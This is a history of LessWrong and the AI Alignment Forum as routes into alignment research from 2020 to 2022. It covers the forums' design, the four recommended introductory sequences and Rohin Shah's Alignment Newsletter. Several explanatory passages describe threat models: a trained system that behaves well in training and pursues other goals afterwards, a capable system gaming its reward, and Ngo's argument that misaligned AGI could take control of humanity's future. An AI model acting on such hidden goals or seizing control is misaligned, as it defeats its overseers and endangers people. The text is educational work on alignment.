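# The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong as ways into alignment research, 2020–2022

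## The two websites and the field a newcomer met in 2020

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked discussion websites where many people first learned about AI alignment, and first published work on it, between 2020 and 2022. AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. LessWrong, which dates from 2009, is a public site about reasoning and AI where anyone may register and post. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a selective site for alignment research only. The same team runs both sites. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if someone with permission adds it.

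Discussion sites are an unusual way into a technical subject. These two mattered because the field was very small and universities hardly taught it.

### Alignment research in 2020

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed the field for a general audience in *What’s been happening in AI alignment?* (2020). He argued that AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, so developers should have a sound technical reason to expect such systems to be beneficial. He thought nobody yet had one. He also thought that virtually everyone in the field accepted this argument but disagreed about much else, including whether AI progress would come in sudden jumps, whether existing methods would suffice given more computing power, and whether advanced AI would take the form of one general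 agent or many separate services. These disputes mattered to beginners because many lines of research made sense only if one side was right.

Much of the work Shah described dealt with one of two problems. The first, called specification or "outer alignment", is that nobody can write down what a system should do in every situation. Researchers hoped to get round this by having the system learn what people want, either from their demonstrations or from their judgments of its behaviour. But a system that learns only from human feedback cannot do better than that feedback. Proposals such as iterated amplification and debate therefore aimed to train a system to approximate what a person would conclude after thinking for an extremely long time.

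The other problem, "inner alignment", arises even if the specification is perfect. Shah explained it with noughts and crosses. A programmer who searches through many possible programs for one that plays the game well may find one that itself searches for winning moves, and so has an objective of its own. If that program is then used to play Connect Four, where a player needs four in a row, it may keep lining up three and lose. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network, and could also produce a system that behaves well in training but pursues something else afterwards.

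Some research fitted neither heading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is for a system to reason and act towards goals. Standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, but every real agent is part of its environment, and this problem was one of MIRI's main topics. Other researchers tried to limit how much a system could affect the world. Shah's talk briefly covered interpretability, the attempt to understand what a trained network is doing, as an aid to all the other work. He had barely touched it in the literature review behind the talk, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, because he had not been following that area. Shah also wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research, so a newcomer could hardly expect to follow the field more closely than he did.

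Very few organisations employed people to do any of this. When Riedel and Deibel catalogued research on the safety of very powerful AI for *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), they counted 17 organisations with an explicit focus on it. Several of these worked mainly on policy or forecasting. The largest producers of technical work were CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Between 2016 and 2020, all 17 together produced about 360 conventionally formatted items, including non-technical work.

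Headcounts are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical staff in 2022, a guess based on team pages and published output. Its figures for earlier years are too high because its model assumes that every organisation has been its present size since it opened. One reader who remembered 2015 put that year's number at 30 at most, while the model gives about 50. The analysis's founding dates are more reliable. Of the roughly 70 technical groups it lists, 16 existed by the end of 2020, so a newcomer that year had few places to apply. Another 23 started in the following two years. Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, all of which later hired alignment researchers, date from 2021.

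Newcomers in 2020 also had few university courses to take. In the winter of 2024, *About This Course* (2024), the web page for a graduate course on alignment, reported that, to the teacher's knowledge, this was only the fifth time a major university had offered the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four had appeared within the previous six months. If that count is right, a student in 2020 had at most one such course available worldwide. The teacher attributed this to the field having grown up mostly outside academia, with many of its founding ideas scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate.

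No journal defined the field's boundaries, so in cataloguing its research Riedel and Deibel had to decide item by item whether concern about advanced AI had motivated the work, a test they admitted was subjective. They also included some blog posts, because a few had been influential without being formally published. A doctorate was possible, but it usually meant coming to alignment from another research area. Shah, for example, had begun his PhD on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year.

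### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The websites were older than most of the employers in the field. According to the EA Forum, a sister discussion site for the effective altruism movement, LessWrong grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog started in November 2006 whose main authors were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. He had arranged them into "sequences", series meant to be read in order like the chapters of a book.

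LessWrong's stated subject was how to think better, and new readers often wondered why so much of it was about AI. Ruby, a member of the site's team, gave two reasons in the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019). The first was that Yudkowsky had also co-founded MIRI, and his writing attracted people who cared about both subjects. The second was that questions about how any mind works are relevant to how human minds work.

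LessWrong's mix of topics put some people off. In March 2015 MIRI opened a separate site for the mathematical problems on its own research agenda (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). According to *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the LessWrong post that advertised the new site, it had to be separate because academics sent to LessWrong had wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter next to the decision theory. Many of the new site's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written on LessWrong (LaVictoire, *Welcome, new contributors!*, 2015).

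Moderators of the new forum could close discussions of general advances in AI and machine learning, which drew an angry response on LessWrong. One critic called the forum an ivory tower and argued that theory and practice advance together. The critic said that a recommendation system that shows whisky advertisements to alcoholics already has a problem with values, and that engineers could start working on it now. A researcher who did work for MIRI replied that a small demonstration of value learning would be welcome on the forum, but held that the problem is easier to solve for an imaginary computer with unlimited power, and that there is little to say about real machines until someone makes progress on that easier version. Neither persuaded the other, but the critic had a point about the audience, because a forum with these rules had little to offer someone who wanted to make neural networks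 safer.

Three years later, the people who ran the sites reached a similar view about scope. LessWrong had meanwhile declined as well-known contributors left for their own blogs, and a new team led by the programmer Oliver Habryka had rebuilt it on new code and relaunched it in late 2017. On 10 July 2018 (the date given in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry), the team announced a trial version of a new research site built on that code. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold (2018) described agent foundations as one of several approaches and said that researchers pursuing it needed to be in touch with those pursuing others. The old forum was also awkward to maintain, and its design made it harder to bring in new people.

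Arnold proposed a "semi-private" forum where a chosen group would talk and everyone else could watch and comment from LessWrong. One LessWrong user immediately objected that they hated the new layer of visible rank, with special marks and votes for approved people, and asked the team to at least hide it. Others were pleased, or only wanted a way to filter out the technical posts. Beginners were still among the first authors. Participants in a MIRI summer programme spent a day of the trial writing up their ideas and posted them all at once, and readers complained that there were too many to digest.

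The finished site opened on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the design's core goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. To that end, the team arranged for researchers to publish three introductory sequences, at about one post a day over the following weeks, and tied the forum closely to LessWrong so that outsiders could join in. Habryka saw a conflict in most sciences between specialists' need to talk without stopping to explain and the field's need for somewhere unknown people can learn and prove themselves. He advised anyone curious about alignment research to go to LessWrong and comment on the Alignment Forum's posts there. The Agent Foundations Forum closed, and the team moved its contents to the new site.

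*Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) gives the Alignment Forum team's fullest explanation of why it chose a forum over a journal or conference. The team wrote that journals and conferences might have been the best choice in the past, but that a well-designed website publishes at once, lets many readers rate the work (which the team likened to peer review) and makes every piece easy to link to. The team also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet settled on common methods, and thought better communication among them was one of the most useful things it could provide. It hoped the forum would become the field's archive as well. The team feared that misaligned AI might be the greatest danger civilisation had ever faced, which made the delays of ordinary publishing seem more serious.

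These are good arguments for speed and for conversation among people who share a background, but they are less relevant to how outsiders would come to trust the results.

The aim of bringing in new researchers was also in tension with the aim of giving established ones a quiet place for discussion. In the same 2021 document, the team reserved direct participation for "deeply established researchers" but promised that up-and-coming ones would find ways in. LessWrong was the way in for most newcomers.

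### How the two sites fitted together

The sites shared their code, database and user accounts, so anyone registered on LessWrong could log in to the Alignment Forum with the same username. Only the Forum's members, between 50 and 100 people, could post and comment there without review. From August 2021, others could submit work to a queue.

When a member published a post on the Alignment Forum, the software automatically copied it to LessWrong with a mark showing where it came from, and anyone on LessWrong could comment on it. Members' comments on the Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong. Posts and comments by ordinary LessWrong users stayed on LessWrong unless a member or an administrator promoted them to the Alignment Forum. A newcomer who read an article on LessWrong therefore saw the whole discussion, while one who read it on the Alignment Forum saw only the comments that members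 had written or that somebody had promoted.

Each site kept its own karma, the score that a post, comment or user gains from other users' votes. On LessWrong a vote could be ordinary or strong, and votes from users with more karma counted for more. Crossposted work showed two numbers on LessWrong. The larger was its LessWrong karma, and the smaller, next to a capital omega, was its Alignment Forum karma. Only votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum changed the second number, and those votes changed both scores whichever site the voter used. Readers on the Alignment Forum saw only the second number. According to Arnold, the scores were separate so that Alignment Forum karma would more closely reflect what technical researchers thought. The separation also gave LessWrong authors a rough public signal of whether specialists had noticed their work. When someone promoted an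 author's work to the Alignment Forum, the author kept ownership of it, could answer comments on it, and began to collect Alignment Forum karma.

Sequences and tags also helped readers find their way through the archive. Any LessWrong user could gather posts into a sequence, which let an author make an argument too long or too subtle for a single post. Tags grouped posts by topic, and the Concepts page listed the tags, with a section for AI. LessWrong accepted posts on almost any subject, so without these features readers had to search for alignment research among essays on other topics.

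By August 2021, nearly three years after the Alignment Forum launched, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to its team. That is roughly two posts a day, few enough for one keen person to follow. Contributors far outnumbered members, so most had presumably come in by promotion.

Newcomers usually began with the introductory sequences, then followed new work through newsletters and yearly reviews and asked questions in comment threads. Some later wrote explanations of other people's research, then posted their own ideas on LessWrong. Readers judged these posts through votes, replies and reviews, and a member of the Alignment Forum might promote them to that site. A smaller number of newcomers turned their posts into papers or used them to support applications for grants or jobs.

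## Learning the basics from the recommended sequences

In its FAQ of August 2021, the AI Alignment Forum recommended four sequences to newcomers. The first was *Embedded Agency*, which Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote at MIRI. The second was *Iterated Amplification* by Paul Christiano, who had moved to the Alignment Research Center. The last two were Shah's *Value Learning* and *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind. The first three had helped launch the forum in 2018, and Ngo's followed in 2020. The forum advised newcomers to read the sequences, then write up some thoughts of their own and post them on LessWrong for feedback.

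Ngo's sequence came last on the list, but it explains why people do alignment research, and the other three are easier to follow after reading it.

### Why advanced AI might be dangerous

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) examines whether such systems could take control of the future away from humanity. Ngo wrote it because the early arguments on this question fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent ones were brief and scattered. The report is about 15,000 words long and has six sections, four of which each defend one premise.

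Ngo argues that humans control the planet because of their intelligence, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace them. His first premise is that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Some systems learn each task separately, while others pick up general skills and apply them to new tasks, as people do. The general kind matters most for work such as running a company, where there is too little data to train a system directly on the task. Once a general system reached human level, its developers could copy it, make it larger than any brain and redesign it.

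The second premise is that these systems will pursue large, long-term goals of their own. Ngo did not think a mathematical theorem could establish this. He instead breaks goal-directedness into six properties, including self-awareness, planning and sensitivity to distant consequences, and argues that training a system for intellectual work may require many of them. The third premise is that the goals will, by default, conflict with what people want. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives two reasons: human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The fourth is that such systems would then gain control of humanity's future. How likely that is depends on how fast AI improves, how well people understand and restrict the systems, and how well people coordinate with each other. Ngo was most confident in the first premise,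 then the fourth, and less confident in the two about goals.

The report uses plain language and many examples from deep learning, but readers were unsure whom it was for. One asked whether Ngo was writing for newcomers or restating the arguments for researchers, and a later reviewer guessed that it was for sceptical researchers. Both newcomers and researchers could finish it able to say which premise they doubted and why. They could also check their objections against those of experienced people, because Ngo published most of the reviewers' substantive comments on the draft in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*.

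### Learning what people want

If AI systems have the wrong goals by default, one obvious remedy is to have them learn the right ones. *Value Learning* examines whether a system could do this by observing human behaviour. Shah built the first part mainly by arranging other researchers' existing posts into a single argument.

That part is about "ambitious" value learning, in which a system infers a utility function, a score for every possible outcome that captures everything people care about. The obstacle is that people make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and the moves are the same in both cases. Even with a complete record of what a person would do in every situation, the system could not separate what they want from the mistakes they make. It has to start with some assumption about human error, and if that assumption is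 wrong, it will infer the wrong values.

Shah then questioned whether anyone needed the utility function at all. The usual argument for it is that humans could not exploit a superintelligent agent, since it would find and fix its own weaknesses, and that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this argument, designers can influence only which function it maximises, and even a slight error could be catastrophic.

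Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theorem rules nothing out. He gave the example of a pocket calculator. If we describe it as aiming to give correct answers, we would wrongly expect it to still answer 8 to 5 + 3 after someone has hit it with a hammer. Shah still expected people to build goal-directed systems and thought those could be dangerous. But if the danger comes from what people choose to build, they can build something else, such as systems that follow human norms or a collection of limited services that keep one another in check. He guessed that many researchers would disagree with how strongly he put this.

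The sequence required only a passing familiarity with machine learning, such as the idea that training picks the settings that make the observed data most probable. After reading it, a reader could ask what any alignment proposal assumes about how to interpret human feedback. Shah also suggested trying to get around the negative results, and thought that doing so might well open a new line of research.

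### Training systems to outdo their teachers

In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano proposed a way for a system to surpass its human teachers while still trying to do what they want. Rewarding the system for results might also let it surpass them, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to score well that they would hate.

Christiano's method is a loop with two steps. In the "amplify" step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the current AI model and combining the answers. In the "distil" step, developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then uses copies of the improved model to answer harder questions. OpenAI compared this to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. But the rules of Go determine whether the program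 won, whereas here the only standard is how the person splits the questions and combines the answers.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on small puzzles. One can be pictured as 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box, so that every number appears once. The task is to find where someone ends up after starting at a given box and following the slips for, say, 63 steps. The teacher can look up single steps and knows how to break a longer question down by going half the distance twice, then adding one more step if the number is odd. Alone, the teacher can manage two or three steps. With a model that has learned to answer three-step questions, the teacher can answer a seven-step question by asking the model twice and adding a step.

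| Round | Longest question the model can already answer | Longest question teacher and model can answer together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 steps |
| 2 | 3 steps | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 steps |
| 3 | 7 steps | 7 + 7 + 1 = 15 steps |
| 4 | 15 steps | 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 steps |
| 5 | 31 steps | 31 + 31 + 1 = 63 steps |

After each round, the model learns to give the new answers without help, and the next round builds on them. The teacher's work stays small throughout, while the model's reach roughly doubles each round. (In the real experiment, the steps ran continuously and in parallel.) Errors also carry over into harder answers, because each answer depends on several easier ones being right.

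On all five puzzles, the method learned at worst modestly more slowly than ordinary training on correct answers, although it never saw those answers for the hard questions. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. But the "teacher" was a short hand-written program, and the researchers chose puzzles that split up neatly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The plan also requires that neither step introduces goals the person does not share, and the puzzles could not test that either.

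Christiano thought the sequence would be easier for readers with a working understanding of machine learning, statistics and online learning (the study of learning from data that arrive bit by bit). Its core is the third of five parts, which describes the same idea from several perspectives, and he advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest. The fourth part lists open problems. By the end, readers were supposed to be able to follow most public discussion of the method. But *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) described the sequence as potentially "quite difficult to understand" and found no other account that was both easy and complete.

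### What it means for an agent to choose

The other three sequences take the idea of an agent with goals for granted. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) asked what it could mean for a system that is itself part of the world to be such an agent. They compared two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Researchers have a good mathematical theory of agents like Alexei, but it does not fit Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change.

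Demski and Garrabrant divided Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems. The first is decision theory. Her choice is one more fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means to compare it with choices she does not make. The second concerns her picture of the world. Under standard probability theory, she starts with a list of possible worlds and crosses off those that conflict with what she sees, but the real world is too big to be on any list she can store. The third, robust delegation, is how she can trust a successor, or a future self, that is more intelligent than she is. The last is that she is made of parts, and a part may end up working towards a goal of its own.

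Each problem comes with partial solutions and their flaws. One example from robust delegation is an agent with only a rough measure of how good its options are. Picking the highest-scoring option is risky because the measure may be most mistaken there. The agent could instead pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of a set of options that people broadly trust. If the measure is wrong by at most 1 point on average over the whole set, it overrates the agent's pick by at most 10 points on average. Picking from the top hundredth raises that limit to 100 points. The mathematics is simple, but nobody knows where the trusted set would come from.

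#### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known example in the sequence is about an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and whose only goal is to get money. The agent is a computer program with access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whichever amount it picks. The program spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is bigger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10.

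Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search will find it, and because 5 is more than 0, the agent will take the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. The agent does not take the 10, so every statement that begins "if the agent takes the 10" counts as true, whatever comes next.
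4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows its own code and can go through these steps too, which means that it can prove this sentence.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system of this kind that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P.
6. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

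Every step of the argument is valid, though it seems circular, and the agent has proved nothing false. The agent goes wrong because "if" in logic means something different from "if" in a person's question "What would happen if I took the ten?" *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a LessWrong post about the puzzle, makes the mistake easier to see by reducing the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5".

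Standard probability theory has trouble here too. To work out what to expect after taking the 10, the agent divides by the probability that it takes the 10. If it already knows it will not take the 10, that probability is zero and the result is undefined.

Readers often suggest that a real agent would never be completely sure of its own behaviour, but Demski and Garrabrant replied that an agent 95% sure of being in this situation can fall into the same trap within that 95%. A little doubt can also lead to absurd conclusions. An agent that always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and conclude that turning right would be a disaster. Another idea is to make the agent try every action at random now and then, but it would then learn what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing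 as a rule. For example, a security guard might get away with one random theft, but nobody would hire a guard who could be expected to steal.

In the comments, one reader asked whether a weaker logic would help, without the rule that a false "if" makes the whole statement true. Dropping that rule would block step 3. Another reader was surprised that the text doesn't mention Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, which gives a standard way to reason about what would have happened. The text partly addresses this. The agent has to consider something that is logically impossible given its code, and most existing theories of "what if" do not cover that.

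People take the ten dollars without any trouble, but Demski and Garrabrant argued that nobody can yet write down how they do it. They thought developers who lacked the right basic concepts would be poorly placed to build powerful systems safely, and that ordinary progress in AI was unlikely to supply those concepts, though they did not expect a future AI system to lose five dollars this way. The sequence does not argue for these views at length, so a reader could follow every step of the example and still not know whether it matters for alignment.

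This sequence needed the most mathematics of the four, mainly probability and some logic. A reader who knew the mathematics could start on the open problems straight away. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, for example, tried to fix the reasoning behind the five-and-ten problem. For background reading, the MIRI page that collected the versions of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) also listed references by topic.

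### Studying without a teacher

These sequences were not a full course, and Shah said that his had no exercises. He suggested substitutes. He himself learned by trying to disprove each post until he understood what it claimed. He also encouraged readers to comment with a short summary of the main point, describe what confused them, or help someone else who was stuck. He was keen to help but could not promise to answer most comments.

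The five-and-ten problem was a good self-test because a reader could close the page and try to reconstruct the six steps. Someone who got stuck might not find help, though. When a related post, *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, confused a reader, its author suggested searching the LessWrong archive, but admitted they had searched it that same day and found nothing particularly good.

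Readers studying alone also had trouble noticing mistakes in the material. The overview of Iterated Amplification in Christiano's sequence assumed that the first round of training would produce an assistant of nearly human ability. A commenter pointed out that this was misleading, that Christiano had said elsewhere he would probably correct it, and that the text had not changed. Other readers disagreed about whether the human teacher stays the same from round to round or is replaced by the amplified system. The teacher stays the same and gets better helpers, which a tutor could have explained quickly.

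Some people studied Shah's sequence in groups. A reading group at Cambridge University worked through part of it in February 2019 (Garriga Alonso, *Ambitious Value Learning*, 2019), and Shah answered another group's questions that May (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence*, 2019). Other readers had the comment threads for discussion.

### Complaints about the list

One reader who started in late 2021 and followed the forum team's advice literally later told the team that they had begun with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list. The reader found it a confusing introduction to alignment, though they came to appreciate it later. They did not realise at first that there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. They suggested adding the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading curriculum and the MLAB machine-learning bootcamp.

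That is one person's experience, as the reader acknowledged, and others loved *Embedded Agency*. In comments on its first post, *Embedded Agents*, one reviewer called it the friendliest explanation yet of MIRI's research agenda, and another said they had never felt they understood MIRI's research before. But these readers already knew of MIRI and wanted to understand it, whereas a beginner needed to know how the topic fitted into the field. When someone asked Garrabrant what share of the alignment problem *Embedded Agency* covered, he declined to weigh it against other approaches, because people might take his answer as an official statement from MIRI. He compared *Embedded Agency* to science and most other alignment research to engineering. When asked what the other big pieces of the problem were, he said he was trying to find that out.

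The writing in *Embedded Agency* had already improved by the time the late-2021 reader arrived. In August 2020, Bensinger and Demski announced a revision of every version in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*, and Demski admitted that the old text had often hinted at an idea without really explaining it. So the confusion probably had more to do with the sequence's place on the list, and Ngo's report could have been put first without any drawback.

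A second commenter thought the whole list was out of date, since it had nothing on interpretability and Christiano's work had moved well beyond iterated amplification. Christiano had said something similar to a reader who found his sequence through the FAQ and noticed that many of the posts were from 2018. He still considered iterated amplification plausible, but he had come to see limits on how capable a system it could train, which had led him to a related method called imitative generalization.

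From the start, none of the recommended sequences showed beginners how to train a neural network or look inside one, even though the forum's early users wanted to see machine-learning research almost as often as theory. During the forum's trial in 2018, its team asked 34 of these users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 4 meant every week or two. Theoretical research of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI scored 4.4, and machine-learning research like that of OpenAI and DeepMind scored 4.2.

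An administrator agreed that the section needed updating and offered to use any replacement paragraph someone sent in, with light edits. Another person replied that they had been meaning to update it for a while and mentioned how much good work had appeared in the previous year and a half.

Parts of the list remained useful. A 2024 curriculum for MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, links to *What is ambitious value learning?*, the opening post of Shah's sequence. But in November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still recommended the same four sequences in the same order, with *Embedded Agency* first, and the suggestions for better courses were still in the comments underneath.

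## Following new research through the Alignment Newsletter and yearly reviews

Most of the recommended sequences dated from 2018, so newcomers who had finished them still had to find out what researchers had done since. Many relied on the *Alignment Newsletter*, the weekly email that Shah edited. They could also read the long reviews of the year's work that a writer known as Larks published each December. Both ended in the summer of 2022.

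### What an issue contained

The newsletter began inside CHAI, as Shah recounted in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). Someone at a seminar suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another, and Shah, who was already collecting papers, offered to do it for everyone. He tested it on colleagues for just under two months, then sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018. By the second issue, it had 141 subscribers.

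At first Shah only wanted to help researchers decide what to read, but his summaries grew longer. In 2021 he described two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" gives the problem and the results, so readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also gives the ideas that led to the results, with examples and no unexplained jargon, so readers can skip the paper. Over the years he wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic.

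Shah's account of a 2021 robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues explained why retraining a robot for a new task can fail and how the researchers' faster method worked. He asked readers to imagine a robot that walks past a person on the right. Its owner wants it to pass on the left but can only nudge its path a little at a time, and somewhere between the two paths the robot walks straight into the person. Training also changes a neural network in small steps, so it may never get past the paths that end in a collision. The researchers removed the penalty for crashing in a simulation, let the robot learn the new route there, and then gradually restored the penalty.

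Shah's opinion followed under its own label. He suspected that the problem might fade in larger networks, because if a network considers both left and right before choosing, a small change could be enough to flip the choice. He tried to keep his own beliefs in the opinion and out of the summary, which held only what a paper's authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because people who write a paper tend to think its ideas are important, and readers need to hear from someone who did not do the work.

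Each issue opened with highlights, the items that Shah thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful. An excellent paper full of practical tips on learning from human feedback could still be left out of the highlights, because many researchers did not work on that topic.

All the summaries also went into a public spreadsheet. Shah wanted people to think of him as its maintainer and of the email as a weekly list of changes to it. A reader who came across an unfamiliar paper or term could search for it there before deciding whether to read the original. This helped most with ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar already covered academic work. In 2019 the spreadsheet had no work from before 2018, and it often lacked good work on agent foundations because Shah found that hard to understand. Someone who had just finished *Embedded Agency* would have had trouble using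 it to find more on the subject, though Shah later devoted a newsletter issue to Cartesian frames, a topic in agent foundations.

### Who read it

Shah published figures after one year and again after three. The counts of openings and clicks below follow from his percentages.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share who opened an issue | just over 50% | about 39% |
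| People who opened an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Share who clicked a link | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People who clicked a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |

The number of subscribers grew to 2.7 times its earlier size, while the share who opened an issue fell by a little under a quarter, so about twice as many people were reading. But the number who clicked through to an original paper or post hardly changed. Shah guessed that his fuller summaries had made clicking less necessary, and that interest naturally fades over time. The figures are rough, since open rates swung between under 20% and over 40% at the start of the pandemic for reasons he never worked out. They also leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter.

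Most subscribers did not work on alignment. Shah estimated in 2019 that only 100 to 200 of them could be technical or policy researchers in the field. He picked 25 subscribers at random and had met or heard of ten. Three of the 25 were students, and six were researchers who had not publicly shown an interest in alignment. The number of outsiders surprised him, because he wrote for specialists and left much of their jargon unexplained. He wondered whether the summaries gave some people only the illusion of understanding.

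Some newcomers, however, were using them sensibly. One second-year college student was building up their knowledge by looking up whatever they did not understand. Another reader followed few of the details but wanted a rough picture of the field, and planned to go back through the archive if they ever took up the subject seriously. Shah listed helping people learn without a mentor among the newsletter's main benefits, though he had not expected this to matter much when he started.

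### Writing for the newsletter

A few people learned by writing summaries for the newsletter. Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, joined in its first year, but each issue still took Shah about 15 hours. By August 2019 he was sending it only every fortnight and had a backlog of more than 100 articles. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) asked for writers who already knew the basic arguments about AI safety and had some knowledge of the topic they wanted to cover. Applicants filled in a form and wrote a trial summary and opinion, which he expected to take one to four hours in total. He wanted people who were likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month. In return they would practise analytical writing, read more papers and get his feedback, though he could not say how much of the feedback would be about alignment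 rather than prose.

The following month, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers, all with the option of being paid. Shah took on six people through the call and found them easier to train than he had expected. Most wrote a fair number of good summaries, and the newsletter became weekly again. By April 2021, though, over half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped writing, and the rest wrote only occasionally. The programme seems to have worked as training, though for very few people. Shah considered it a success but chose not to recruit again.

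### The influence of one editor

Shah's main worry was what he called an information cascade. If nearly everyone in the field reads the same newsletter, they may all pick up a belief from it and then become too sure of it because everyone around them agrees. To reduce this risk, and to avoid alienating people, he kept strong criticism out of the public version, though CHAI's internal version included it. He also predicted that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it about nine times in ten.

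In 2019 Shah was not very worried about his influence on readers. He expected them to forget most individual ideas, and his frequent opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had not made it go away. A commenter added that labelling the opinions made it obvious that Shah could disagree with a paper. Shah replied that people often agree uncritically with journalists too, and that he was mainly thinking of researchers reading outside their own areas. Beginners were even more vulnerable, since every area was new to them.

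To remedy this, the commenter suggested having several people write opinions, ideally two on the same paper. Shah had hoped for something like this from his new contributors. He felt that his views had become idiosyncratic and that he had got worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view. But most of the contributors gradually stopped contributing, and his selection of articles narrowed. In 2021 he told readers that he now chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably choose quite differently. He said the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field, and warned readers not to treat it as an evaluation of anyone's work.

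Readers seldom corrected Shah in public. In the first year, he received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague. One reader explained that email subscribers would never see a comment on the forums, and that Shah's mildness made objecting feel less urgent.

### What surveys found

Shah's 2021 reader survey drew 66 responses, disproportionately from people in the field. Respondents rated the newsletter 4.5 out of 5 overall. Ordinary summaries scored 4.3, opinions just under 4, and issues on a single topic 3.9, the lowest of any component. The benefit respondents mentioned most often was keeping up, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum.

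A larger survey in June and July 2022 compared about two dozen ways of learning about alignment. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, ran the survey and kept his role quiet to avoid influencing the answers. Ninety-nine people rated the resources they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Filan ranked the resources by multiplying each one's average rating by the number of people who had used it. The newsletter came second among people trying to enter the field, behind the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Among people paid to do technical alignment research, conversations with other researchers came first and talks second.

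Those paid researchers did give the newsletter an average of 3.2, one of their highest scores, but judging by the totals, no more than six of them rated it. They were fairly likely to recommend it to colleagues. For newcomers, they preferred the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and Robert Miles's videos, and neither the newsletter nor *Embedded Agency* was among their top five. The newsletter's results are probably a little too favorable, because Shah advertised the survey in it.

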